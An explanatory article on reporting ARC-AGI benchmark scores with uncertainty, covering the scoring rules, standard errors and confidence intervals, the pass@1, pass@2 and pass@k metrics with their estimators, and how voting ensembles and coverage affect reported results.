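# Reporting ARC-AGI Scores with Uncertainty: Confidence Intervals, Paired Tests and the Difference between pass@1 and pass@2

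## What an ARC-AGI score is and where chance enters it

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of benchmarks made of small abstract puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system works out a new rule from a few examples, rather than how much it has learned beforehand. Every puzzle therefore has its own rule, and none needs language or specialist knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series, tests commercial models on it and runs yearly competitions.

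ARC-AGI results are usually reported as a single percentage from one run through the puzzles. That percentage depends partly on the system's ability and partly on luck, and luck can change it considerably when the set has only 100 or 120 puzzles. To estimate the effect of luck, we first need to know what the percentage counts.

### From a task to an answer

A puzzle, or task, has two parts. The demonstration pairs, typically three of them, each show an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it. Then come one or more test inputs, for which the solver has to produce the output. A grid can be anything from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell holds a digit from 0 to 9, which people see as a colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has an example small enough to print whole:

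| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with its one non-zero digit, so the answer is four 8s. Real tasks are more complex. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape.

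The solver chooses the height and width of the output and fills every cell, and it earns credit only if the whole grid is exactly right. An answer of three 8s and a 0 would have three of its four cells right and score zero. Some teams track the share of correct cells while they develop a system, but that share is not an ARC-AGI score and will normally be much higher than the score.

Blind guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but practically nothing on ARC-AGI, because the answer must match exactly and even a 3×3 grid has a billion possible fillings. The luck in an ARC-AGI score therefore comes from other sources.

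A solver may submit two answers for each test input and gets credit if either is correct. ARC Prize uses this rule in its competition and in its tests of people. However, the description that accompanies the task files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives the number of trials as two in one place and three in another.

### From answers to a percentage

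Most tasks have one test input, but some have more. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the candidate tasks tried out on human volunteers, 68% had one test input, 29% had two, and the rest had three or four. When a system solves only some of a task's test inputs, whoever calculates the score must choose how to count that task.

An evaluation set might have two tasks. Task A has one test input, and the system solves it. Task B has two, and the system solves one of them.

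| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks, with every input right | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Single test inputs, pooled | 2 of 3 | 66.7% |
| Fraction of inputs solved in each task, averaged over tasks | (1 + ½) ÷ 2 | 75% |

The same answers produce scores 25 points apart. ARC-AGI-2 scores follow the rule in the bottom row. For N tasks, where task i has mᵢ test inputs and the system solves cᵢ of them within two attempts each, the score is

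score = (1/N) × (c₁/m₁ + c₂/m₂ + … + c_N/m_N).

ARC Prize's descriptions don't make clear whether a score is based on whole tasks or on individual test inputs. In the notes to the task files, ARC Prize counts a task as solved only when all its test inputs are right, which is the whole-task rule. *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize's page for entrants, defines the final score as "the average across all task test outputs", which a reader could take to mean that inputs are pooled across tasks.

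The published scores show that tasks can earn partial credit and that each task has equal weight. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 37 scores on ARC-AGI-1 for models dated June to November 2026, all from a hidden set of 100 tasks. If only fully solved tasks counted, every score would be a whole percentage, but values such as 98.5%, 94.5% and 87.5% are common. Of the 37 scores, 32 are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with half credit on two-input tasks. The other five (22.7%, 87.2%, 90.2%, 90.7% and 91.2%) are the rounded results of a three-input task adding a third or two thirds of a point. Scoring all test inputs as one pool would not produce this pattern. With 105 inputs, for example, scores would move in steps of 0.95 points. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports competition results that also fit partial credit. The winning scores on the 120-task private set were 24.03%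 in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, which correspond to 28⅚ and 109½ tasks.

The counting rules differ less on a full evaluation set than in the toy example, but the difference is still not negligible. A system that solves exactly one input in each of ten two-input tasks gets credit for five tasks under the official rule and none under the whole-task rule, a difference of 4.2 points on a 120-task set. Anyone who computes a score with their own code should therefore state which rule they used.

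### Three versions and their sets

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share the grid format. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games.

| Version | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games with 183 levels | hidden games | hidden games |

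Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are not public, but ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models. It requires the companies to keep no data, but acknowledges that some could leak over time. Very few people have access to the private set, which decides the competition ranking. Both grid versions also come with public training tasks, which do not count towards a score.

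Scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard of commercial models come from the semi-private set, where each task is worth 1 percentage point on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.83 points on ARC-AGI-2. A team that tests its own system on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks gets a finer scale, at 0.25 points per task, but the model's training data may have included those tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 needs a different score because its tasks are games, in which a player takes many actions instead of submitting an answer. For each level, ARC Prize compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median count among people playing the game for the first time. To score a completed level, it divides the human count by the system's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. A system that takes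 fewer actions than the baseline can score at most 1.15 on a level.

The game score is an average over levels weighted by level number, so later, harder levels count more. In a five-level game the weights add up to 15, so a system that completes the first four levels and fails the last can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. If it took twice as many actions as people on each of those four levels, it gets 16.7%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores. ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalent of the pass@1 and pass@2 figures used for the grid versions (the share solved with one or with two submitted answers), because its scoring doesn't involve two attempts at an answer.

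### Where scores stand in December 2026

The best models score close to the maximum on the grid versions. ARC Prize's results page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, dated 17 November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 98.5%, 94.2% and 99.09%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.72%. In May 2025, the best model that Chollet and colleagues listed on ARC-AGI-2 scored 3.0%. The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and keeps its notes. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

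The top models differ by only a few tasks. Ten models on the list are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 earned credit equivalent to 115 tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon earned 113. That two-task lead might reflect a better model, or it might disappear in a second run.

### One run per system

ARC Prize's testing policy, as of 23 November 2026, states: "A single run is used, we do not average scores across runs." The policy also caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC-AGI-3 runs have exceeded that cap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, lists a cost of about $26,000 for the semi-private run behind the best standard-harness score, and about $17,000 to $50,000 for the model's other settings. Nobody routinely repeats runs at those prices, understandably, so the leaderboard contains no information about how much a score would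 vary between runs.

For the public tasks of the grid versions, ARC Prize posts the models' outputs, the score on each task, and the time and cost on HuggingFace, a website for sharing models and data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* page arranges the released attempts as a table of 526 items by 80 test-takers. Outsiders can use these records to see which tasks a system solved and to compare two systems task by task. For the hidden sets, the public gets only the total score, since task-by-task records could reveal the tasks.

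### Two sources of chance

Chance first enters a score through the choice of tasks. Every system faces the same 120 tasks in a set, but most readers take the score as a sign of how a system does on puzzles of this kind, and the set is one sample of them. Chollet and colleagues sorted candidate tasks into public, semi-private and private groups of matching difficulty for people. A different and equally fair sorting would have put other tasks into the semi-private set, and every model on the leaderboard would have a somewhat different score.

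The other source of chance is variation between runs of the same model. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece by a random draw, weighted towards the likelier continuations, so it can reason differently and produce a different grid when given the same task twice. Technical failures, such as requests to a company's servers timing out, can also change the score. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, when a model fails to produce a full set of outputs, the missing tasks count as wrong.

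### The vocabulary, with a coin

Coin tosses can introduce the statistical terms. A fair coin comes up heads half the time in the long run. But if you toss it 120 times, once for each task in an ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, the chance of getting exactly 60 heads is only about 1 in 14.

The **standard error** is the typical distance between the result of one such series and the long-run value. For a share p in n independent tosses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.5 × 0.5/120) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of series land within two standard errors of the long-run value, or between 41% and 59% heads. The standard error is 5 points with 100 tosses and 2.5 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

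A **percentage point** is the unit for the difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 60% is a rise of 10 percentage points, but also of 20%, since 10 is a fifth of 50. A report that confuses the two can make this improvement look twice or half as large as it is, and readers may not notice.

Suppose a coin that may be bent gives 72 heads in 120 tosses, or 60%. A **95% confidence interval** is a range around that result, made by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual formula is the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 51% to 69%. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, although people often misread it as the probability that this particular range contains the true value.

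The **p-value** is the probability that 120 tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed, in either direction. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. For 72 heads, p is about 0.04. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. For 66 heads, or 55%, p is about 0.32, so a fair coin would land at least this far from 50% nearly a third of the time.

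An evaluation set is only partly like the 120 tosses, because a system's chance of success can differ from task to task. One system might always solve half of all ARC-like tasks and never solve the other half. If it scores 50% on a set of 120 single-input tasks, it will score 50% every time it runs on that set. Its scores on fresh sets of 120 will still scatter around 50% with a standard error of 4.6 points, because each set may contain more or fewer of the tasks it can solve. Another system might have an even chance on every task, and its score would vary with the same standard error even when the tasks stay the same. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from a single score of 50%.

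The same arithmetic limits how closely scores on matched sets can be expected to agree. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page describes scores on the version's three evaluation sets as comparable, with an expected difference below one percentage point if the system has not overfitted (tuned itself to particular tasks). The sets can be that close in average difficulty, but if a system solves about half of such tasks, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 120 will still have a standard error of about 6.5 points from chance alone (4.6 times the square root of two).

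## Choose the metric: pass@1, pass@2 or pass@k

The two-answer rule makes pass@2 the official ARC-AGI metric, but many papers report pass@1 or pass@k, where k is some larger number of answers. The choice of metric can change the same system's score by more than 20 points. The metric names also don't specify how the system arrived at the answers it submitted, which can matter as much as how many it submitted.

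### What the names mean

**pass@1** is the share of tasks or test inputs that a system solves with a single submitted answer. **pass@k** is the share it solves when it may submit up to k answers and at least one must be correct, so **pass@2** allows two. Because each test input gets its own two attempts, a system can earn full credit for a two-input task by solving one input with its first answer and the other with its second.

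A team may draw k random samples from a model and count the input as solved if any of them is right, which we call *random* pass@k. Or it may generate a larger pool of samples, rank them, and submit the k best, which we call *ranked* pass@k. Ranked pass@k measures the whole system, including the step that selects answers, rather than just the model's ordinary output. If k equals the size of the pool, ranking no longer matters, and pass@k is the coverage, or how often the right answer is anywhere in the pool.

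Papers use these metric names inconsistently. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), pass@1 is the share of tasks whose top-scoring output is right, and in the main results that output is chosen by a vote over many samples. *ArcMemo* (2025) calls the official metric "oracle@k" and computes it from random runs. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a metric called ARC/maj@N in the code of a small model, URM. The code draws N predictions at random, weighted by the model's confidence, and keeps the most confident one, although the name suggests a majority vote.

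### Why ARC-AGI allows two attempts

A few demonstration pairs can fit more than one rule. Suppose they all show a line of three cells growing to six. The rule could be "add three cells" or "double the length", which would turn a test line of four cells into seven or eight. A solver with two attempts can submit both answers. ARC Prize (2025), in its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, says the main reason for pass@2 is that some tasks are explicitly ambiguous and need two guesses. The second attempt also guards against unintended ambiguity and mistakes in the data.

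The two-attempt rule also matches the human tests. Chollet and colleagues kept a candidate task for ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two participants had solved one or more of its test inputs within their first two attempts.

The original rule, in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), allowed three trials per test input, to cover slight ambiguity and slips in filling in the grid. The solver also learned after each trial whether its answer was right. A mention of three trials in ARC Prize's notes to the ARC-AGI-2 task files matches this older rule, but the current number is two. Competition entrants must now submit exactly two outputs for every test input, so a system can't use the failure of its first answer to improve its second.

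Extra attempts can raise people's scores considerably. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) gave participants three attempts at the first test input of each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and told them after each attempt whether it was correct. Their average success rate was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. The second attempt added 12.4 points for people, but much less for the two AI systems listed for comparison. A simple prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 19.3% to 20.7% on 150 of the tasks, and a system that had GPT-4o write programs went from 38.5% to 42.0%.

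Such figures are easy to mislabel. ARC Prize's launch post lists a human average of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1, in a table whose note describes all scores as pass@2. That matches the three-attempt average in H-ARC, where the two-attempt average is four points lower.

### How much a second attempt adds

Let p be a system's chance of solving a particular task with one attempt, and assume for now that each task has one test input. If two attempts are independent, both fail with probability (1 − p)², so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Averaging over all tasks gives

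pass@1 = mean of p

pass@2 = mean of 1 − (1 − p)².

For k independent attempts, k replaces the exponent 2. The three systems below all score 40% at pass@1 on a set of 100 tasks:

| System | Expected pass@1 | Expected pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves 40 tasks, never the other 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Always solves 20, solves 40 half the time, never the other 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Has a 40% chance on every task | 40% | 64% |

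The first system gains nothing from a second attempt, because it repeats its successes and its failures. The third gains 24 points, because every failure has a 40% chance of turning into a success. What separates the three is how much p varies between tasks. If m is the mean of p and V its variance, the formula for pass@2 becomes

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − V.

The pass@1 score gives m but not V. Finding V requires task-level data, either several results for each task or at least a record of which tasks each of two runs solved. Without that data, a pass@1 of 40% is compatible with any pass@2 from 40% to 64%, and a pass@2 of 64% is compatible with any pass@1 in the same range.

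At the top of the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard, ten models are tied at 98.5% under the official metric. If each model's two attempts were independent, its pass@1 could be anywhere from 87.8% to 98.5%, so the tied models might differ by ten points for a user who takes the first answer.

Task-level results from two runs can show where a real system lies between having the same chance on every task and having fixed successes and failures. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 twice on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. To pass a task, the model had to pass five different exercises on its rule, which is stricter than the usual test. It passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both. The runs averaged 46.6%, while the model passed 227 tasks, or 56.8%, in at least one run. That second figure would have been about 71.5% if the model had the same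 chance on every task, and 46.6% if its successes and failures were fixed.

The formula fails when the attempts depend on each other. Suppose a solver recognises both readings of the ambiguous line and picks one at random. Its p is 0.5, so two independent attempts succeed 75% of the time, but it would succeed every time if it submitted one answer for each reading. Dependence can also lower the score. In H-ARC, first-attempt success averaged 47.8% with a standard deviation of 23.2 points across tasks, which would imply a pass@2 of about 67% if attempts were independent. The actual figure was 60.2%, even with feedback. This is probably because participants differ in ability, so someone who has just failed a task is more likely than average to fail it again.

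### Estimating pass@k from a handful of samples

In practice, a team has to estimate p from a limited number of samples. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average when k > 1.

Suppose a model generates n = 5 samples for one test input and c = 2 of them are right. The observed success rate is 0.4, and the formula for two independent attempts then gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, proposed a different calculation:

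estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two samples out of five can be chosen in 10 ways. Three of these pairs contain only wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

The naive formula gives a lower estimate because it treats the two attempts as draws from the five samples with replacement. One time in five, the second draw repeats the first and adds no new chance of success. The formula from Chen and colleagues counts only pairs of separate samples, which matches two real attempts.

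It may look as though 0.64 is the better answer, since it is the true pass@2 for p = 0.4. But the model won't always get exactly two out of five. The table shows every possible result for a model whose true p is 0.4:

| Correct samples out of 5 | Probability | Naive estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
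| 4 | 7.7% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| **Average, weighted by probability** | | **0.592** | **0.640** |

The unbiased estimate is too high or too low in any single case but averages to the true value, while the naive estimate averages 4.8 points too low. For k = 2, the naive estimate's shortfall on a task is p(1 − p)/n, which can reach 5 points with five samples and 12.5 points with two. Because the shortfall shrinks as n grows, a team can appear to improve its system just by taking more samples. Chen and colleagues found that, for larger k, some shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k.

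The score for a whole evaluation set is the formula's value for each test input, averaged within tasks and then over tasks. Pooling the correct samples from all tasks before applying the formula would treat every task as equally hard and repeat the error in the 40% example. *ArcMemo* uses an equivalent procedure with three runs, scoring each of the three possible pairs of runs as a two-attempt submission and averaging the results. A test input solved in one of the three runs gets ⅔ credit, and one solved in two gets full credit.

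The n samples have to be independent draws for the same input. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises code-generation research that uses the number of test cases run on a single program as n. The equivalent mistake in ARC-AGI would be to count a task's two test inputs as two samples. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) acknowledges that the estimator may be slightly biased when the samples come from one shared search. The estimator still gives the probability that a random subset of those samples contains a correct answer, but a new search might have produced different samples.

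### Random samples and best-ranked candidates

The unbiased estimator gives random pass@2, the probability that at least one of two randomly chosen samples is correct. An official ARC-AGI score is usually ranked pass@2, because a system with many samples can submit the two it ranks highest instead of two at random. Chollet's 2019 paper sketched a solver that would rank candidate programs and use the top three, one for each trial allowed at the time.

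Ranking samples by vote can raise or lower the score compared with submitting two at random. If two of five samples are right and agree with each other, while the three wrong ones all differ, the right answer ranks first and the input scores 1, against 0.70 for random pairs. If only one sample is right and the other four form two pairs of matching wrong answers, both submitted grids are wrong and the input scores 0, against 0.40 for random pairs.

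*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) labels its metric clearly. The system runs eight search processes per task and submits the two best programs after a vote that favours diversity, and the paper states that its pass@2 is not a statistical estimate from random sampling. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports ranked pass@k at several values of k. There, a high score at large k means that the right grid is somewhere among the model's predictions, and a high pass@1 means that it is ranked first.

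The results for Codex show how much these quantities can differ. On 164 programming problems, a fine-tuned version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% with one random sample. When Chen and colleagues generated 100 samples per problem and kept the one the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples was right on 77.5% of the problems, which is the success rate for a user who can check all 100 programs and keep one that works. An ARC-AGI solver can check a program against the demonstration pairs, but not against the hidden answer.

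### Better candidates or better selection?

Comparing random and ranked scores can help explain why one system beats another. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) makes this comparison on the 400 public evaluation tasks for two systems that both use DeepSeek V3.2.

In the "pipeline" system, five agents study the demonstration pairs and write down patterns, and five more agents each turn these notes into a Python program. The "orchestrator" system starts the same way, but an agent whose program fails can request another round of pattern-finding. Both systems produce about five candidate programs per task. They rank the programs by the share of demonstration pairs each one reproduces, merge programs that predict the same test grid, and submit the top two predictions.

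| | Pipeline | Orchestrator | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pass@1 | 46.40% | 56.21% | 9.81 |
| Ranked pass@1 | 54.75% | not reported | |
| Ranked pass@2 | 57.50% | 67.25% | 9.75 |
| Any candidate right (approximate) | 60.5% | 70.8% | about 10 |

The last row follows from Moghe and Chin's statement that selection recovers about 95% of the tasks for which a correct candidate exists. In the pipeline column, the same set of programs scores anywhere from 46% to about 61%, depending on the label. Choosing the first answer well adds 8.35 points, while a second answer adds only 2.75.

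Moghe and Chin conclude that the orchestrator wins by generating better candidates, not by selecting better among them. They argue that better selection would have raised ranked pass@2 much more than random pass@1, since the random figure involves no ranking. Instead, the two gains are nearly equal. (The interval on the pass@2 gain excludes zero.)

The bottom row of the table supports this conclusion more strongly than the matching gains do. A perfect selector could have raised the pipeline's score from 57.5% to only about 60.5%. The orchestrator scores 67.25%, so at least 6 or 7 points of its gain must come from a different pool of candidates.

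Matching gains could arise in other ways. Imagine a system with a right answer among its candidates on 50 of 100 tasks. On each of these, three of five candidates are right, and the ranking places a right one in the top two for 40 tasks. Random pass@1 is 30% and ranked pass@2 is 40%. Suppose a new version gets four of five right on the same 50 tasks, so the ranking succeeds on all of them. Both scores rise by 10 points, but the new version can't solve any task that was out of reach before, as the unchanged coverage of 50% shows.

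Random pass@1 also involves selection, because agents can revise their programs after checking them against the demonstration pairs. An orchestrator agent has up to 15 rounds of revision and stops as soon as its program reproduces all the pairs, so each "candidate" has already been selected from a series of checked tries. A pipeline agent gets one round of revision, and only if its program reproduces at least half of the pairs but not all. Suppose that each try has a 30% chance of being right and that the demonstrations expose every wrong program. Allowing up to three tries then raises random pass@1 from 30% to 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, even though each try is no more likely to be right.

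Moghe and Chin have some evidence against this explanation. Removing revision from the pipeline lowered its score by only 0.75 points, and on 31 of the 45 tasks that the orchestrator solved and the pipeline did not, the winning agent had requested new pattern-finding. But the effect of one round of revision is weak evidence about the effect of 15 rounds, and an agent that requested new patterns might also have succeeded by trying again without them. Running the orchestrator with the request option switched off would test the explanation directly, but Moghe and Chin did not do this because of the cost.

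One task they describe in detail shows how ranked pass@2 can depend on both generating a correct candidate and selecting it. The solver has to draw a border, and two rules for its thickness, one arithmetic and one geometric, fit all five demonstration pairs. All five pipeline agents chose the arithmetic rule, which makes the border one cell too thick on the test input. Four of the five orchestrator agents did the same, and the fifth asked for new patterns and found the geometric rule. The orchestrator's random pass@1 is 20% and its random pass@2 is 40%, but its ranked pass@2 is 100%, because merging the four identical predictions freed the second submission for the correct one. Without the merging step, the system would have submitted the same wrong grid twice.

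The closeness of the two gains, 9.81 and 9.75 points, also deserves little weight. They differ by 0.06 points, or a quarter of one task. Each system ran only once, and Moghe and Chin put the noise in a single run at roughly two points either way. Their data support the claim that most of the improvement happened before the final choice of two answers, but they don't establish whether it came from better ideas or from more checked tries.

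### Which metric to report

The right metric depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| How does the system compare with official ARC-AGI scores? | pass@2 on the two answers it submits |
| How often will a user who gets one answer get the right one? | pass@1 on the answer the system puts first |
| How good is the model's typical output, without selection? | Random pass@1, averaged over several samples |
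| Could a better selection step raise the score? | Coverage of the whole pool, next to the ranked score |
| Does the system solve the same tasks every time? | Share of tasks solved in every run |

Pass@2 does not suit every exercise. Beger and colleagues tested whether models that solve an ARC task can also use its rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether grid pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. They did not use pass@2 as their main metric because they wanted to measure command of one rule across several uses, and because pass@2 does not apply cleanly to all five exercises. On a yes-or-no judgement, for example, a solver with two attempts could answer "yes" and then "no" and always be right. They instead report the share of tasks on which a model passes all five exercises in the same run.

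Pass@k measures something different when k is large than when it is small, and the change can reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* illustrates this with two imaginary systems on three problems. The first has success probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@11 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
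| First system | 53.4% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Second system | 13.3% | 24.2% | 66.5% | 69.2% | 99.8% |

The paper puts the crossing at roughly k = 20, but the formula for independent attempts gives 11. The first system is far better for anyone who can submit one or two answers, and the second is better only for someone who can check a dozen.

The best settings for a model also depend on k. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes a typical sample worse but the set of samples more varied. If pass@1 and pass@100 are each measured at their own best settings, they describe different configurations, so a report should give the settings for each.

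A comparison should use the same metric for both systems. Moghe and Chin report that their systems raise a 15.50% baseline by about 52 points, but the baseline is a pass@1 score from a single model call, and the 67.25% result is a ranked pass@2 score. In a smaller comparison from their tables, the pipeline beats a one-call system that reasons before answering by 27.50 points when the pipeline gets two attempts and the one-call system gets one, and by 24.75 points when both get one. The second attempt accounts for the extra 2.75 points.

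A complete label for the pipeline's score would be "57.50% ranked pass@2 (top two distinct predictions from five candidates per task), 54.75% with the first prediction alone, 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, one run."

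## Report ensembles and voting separately from the single model

Many ARC-AGI systems answer each test input hundreds of times, count the answers as votes and submit the most popular ones. Such a system is an ensemble, and voting can raise its score by ten points or more without changing the model. A report should give the single model's score next to the ensemble's so readers can see how much the extra computation added.

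### How an augmentation ensemble works

Voting helps only if the answers vary. A model run without random sampling would give the same answer every time, so teams change the task. They rotate it, mirror it or swap its colours, which removes no information but often changes the model's output. Researchers call these versions augmentations.

Suppose a task's rule is to move its one coloured cell one step to the right, and the test input is a 2×2 grid with a 3 in the top left corner (3 0 / 0 0).

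1. The system picks a rotation or reflection and an exchange of colours, and applies them to every grid in the task, including the demonstrations. With a quarter turn clockwise and a swap of 3 and 7, the test input becomes 0 7 / 0 0, and the rule becomes "move the cell a step down".
2. The model answers this version. If it has worked out the rule, it produces 0 0 / 0 7.
3. The system undoes the changes. It swaps the colours back and turns the grid a quarter turn anticlockwise, which gives 0 3 / 0 0, the right answer to the original task.
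4. It repeats the first three steps with other versions and counts how often each grid comes up.
5. It submits the two grids with the most votes.

A square has eight rotations and reflections, and ten colours have about 3.6 million arrangements, so the number of possible versions is practically unlimited. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* applies this procedure to the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Their 419 test inputs become 368,150 versions, about 880 each. The model's average confidence breaks ties in the vote.

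The effect of voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Here are three invented tasks with 1,000 votes each:

| | Votes for the right grid | Votes for the most popular wrong grids | Chance that a single pass is right | Is the top grid right? | Is one of the top two right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 200 | 30, 25 | 20% | yes | yes |
| Task B | 400 | 550, 10 | 40% | no | yes |
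| Task C | 50 | 300, 200 | 5% | no | no |

On Task A the mistakes are scattered, so the correct grid wins with only a fifth of the votes. On Task B a single pass is right 40% of the time, but one repeated mistake gets more votes than the correct grid, so the first answer is wrong and the second is right. Over the three tasks, a single pass scores 21.7% on average, the top grid 33.3% and the top two 66.7%, while coverage is 100%.

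(Papers often call this majority voting, but the winning grid only needs more votes than any other.)

### The Tiny Recursive Model with and without votes

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, is a network of only 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* measures how much of TRM's score comes from voting. The experiment ran one released version of the network on the 400 public evaluation tasks. In one condition, the model received each test input once, in its original form. In the other, it received 1,000 augmented versions of each input, and the system submitted the grid with the most votes.

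The single pass scored 29.25% (117 tasks), and the vote scored 40.00% (160 tasks). Both scores are pass@1, so the 10.75-point gain does not come from submitting a second answer.

The 40.00% score is legitimate because the system chose its answers without seeing the solutions, but it is the score for the network with a thousand passes per test input. A single run of the same network should score about 29%, so saying that "a 7-million-parameter model scores 40%" leaves out the step that produced more than a quarter of the solved tasks. The experiment didn't include ensemble sizes between 1 and 1,000, so we don't know whether 50 votes would have scored nearly as well.

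Voting also can't make up for an ability the model lacks. With each task, TRM receives an identifier that points to a set of numbers it learned for that task. Replacing the identifiers with a blank or random one reduced the score to 0.00%, even with all 1,000 votes.

TRM can use so many votes because it is fast. One pass takes 31.9 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, so 1,000 passes in a row take about 32 seconds. Llama 3 8B, a language model that the researchers tested on the same hardware, takes 4.17 seconds per pass, so 1,000 passes would take about 70 minutes. Speed is an advantage of TRM's design, and the ensemble is a sensible way to use it, but being fast is different from being right more often on the first try.

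### Coverage is a ceiling for selection

The hybrid model in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* is a variant of TRM with some of its layers replaced by another type. Its results show how far a vote can fall short of the best possible choice:

| What counts as success | Score | Equivalent in tasks, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The grid with the most votes is right (pass@1) | 40.50% | 162 |
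| One of the top two is right (pass@2) | 45.88% | 183½ |
| One of the top five is right | 51.88% | 207½ |
| Any candidate is right (coverage) | 69.75% | 279 |

This system scores 45.88% under the official metric, pass@2. Better selection from the same candidates could raise that to at most 69.75%, a gain of 23.9 points, because the correct grid is missing from the pool for the equivalent of 121 tasks. Any further gain would require better candidates or more of them.

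A real selector would probably fall far short of that bound. In 880 passes, the hybrid produces about 340 different grids per test input. On average, the top grid gets 33% of the votes and the runner-up about 9%, which leaves about 500 votes for the other 338 grids, or about 1.5 each. A right answer that appears only once counts towards coverage, but the vote count does not distinguish it from hundreds of wrong answers that also appear once.

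For the same reason, coverage is not a score that a user would get. Someone who received all 340 grids would have to recognise the right one, which largely means solving the task. As an extreme example, if the answer to a task were a single cell, a program that listed all ten digits would have 100% coverage without looking at the demonstrations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports a milder case, in which a version of TRM 0.3% of the way through training had a right answer among 1,000 samples for 1.63% of tasks, but a pass@1 of zero.

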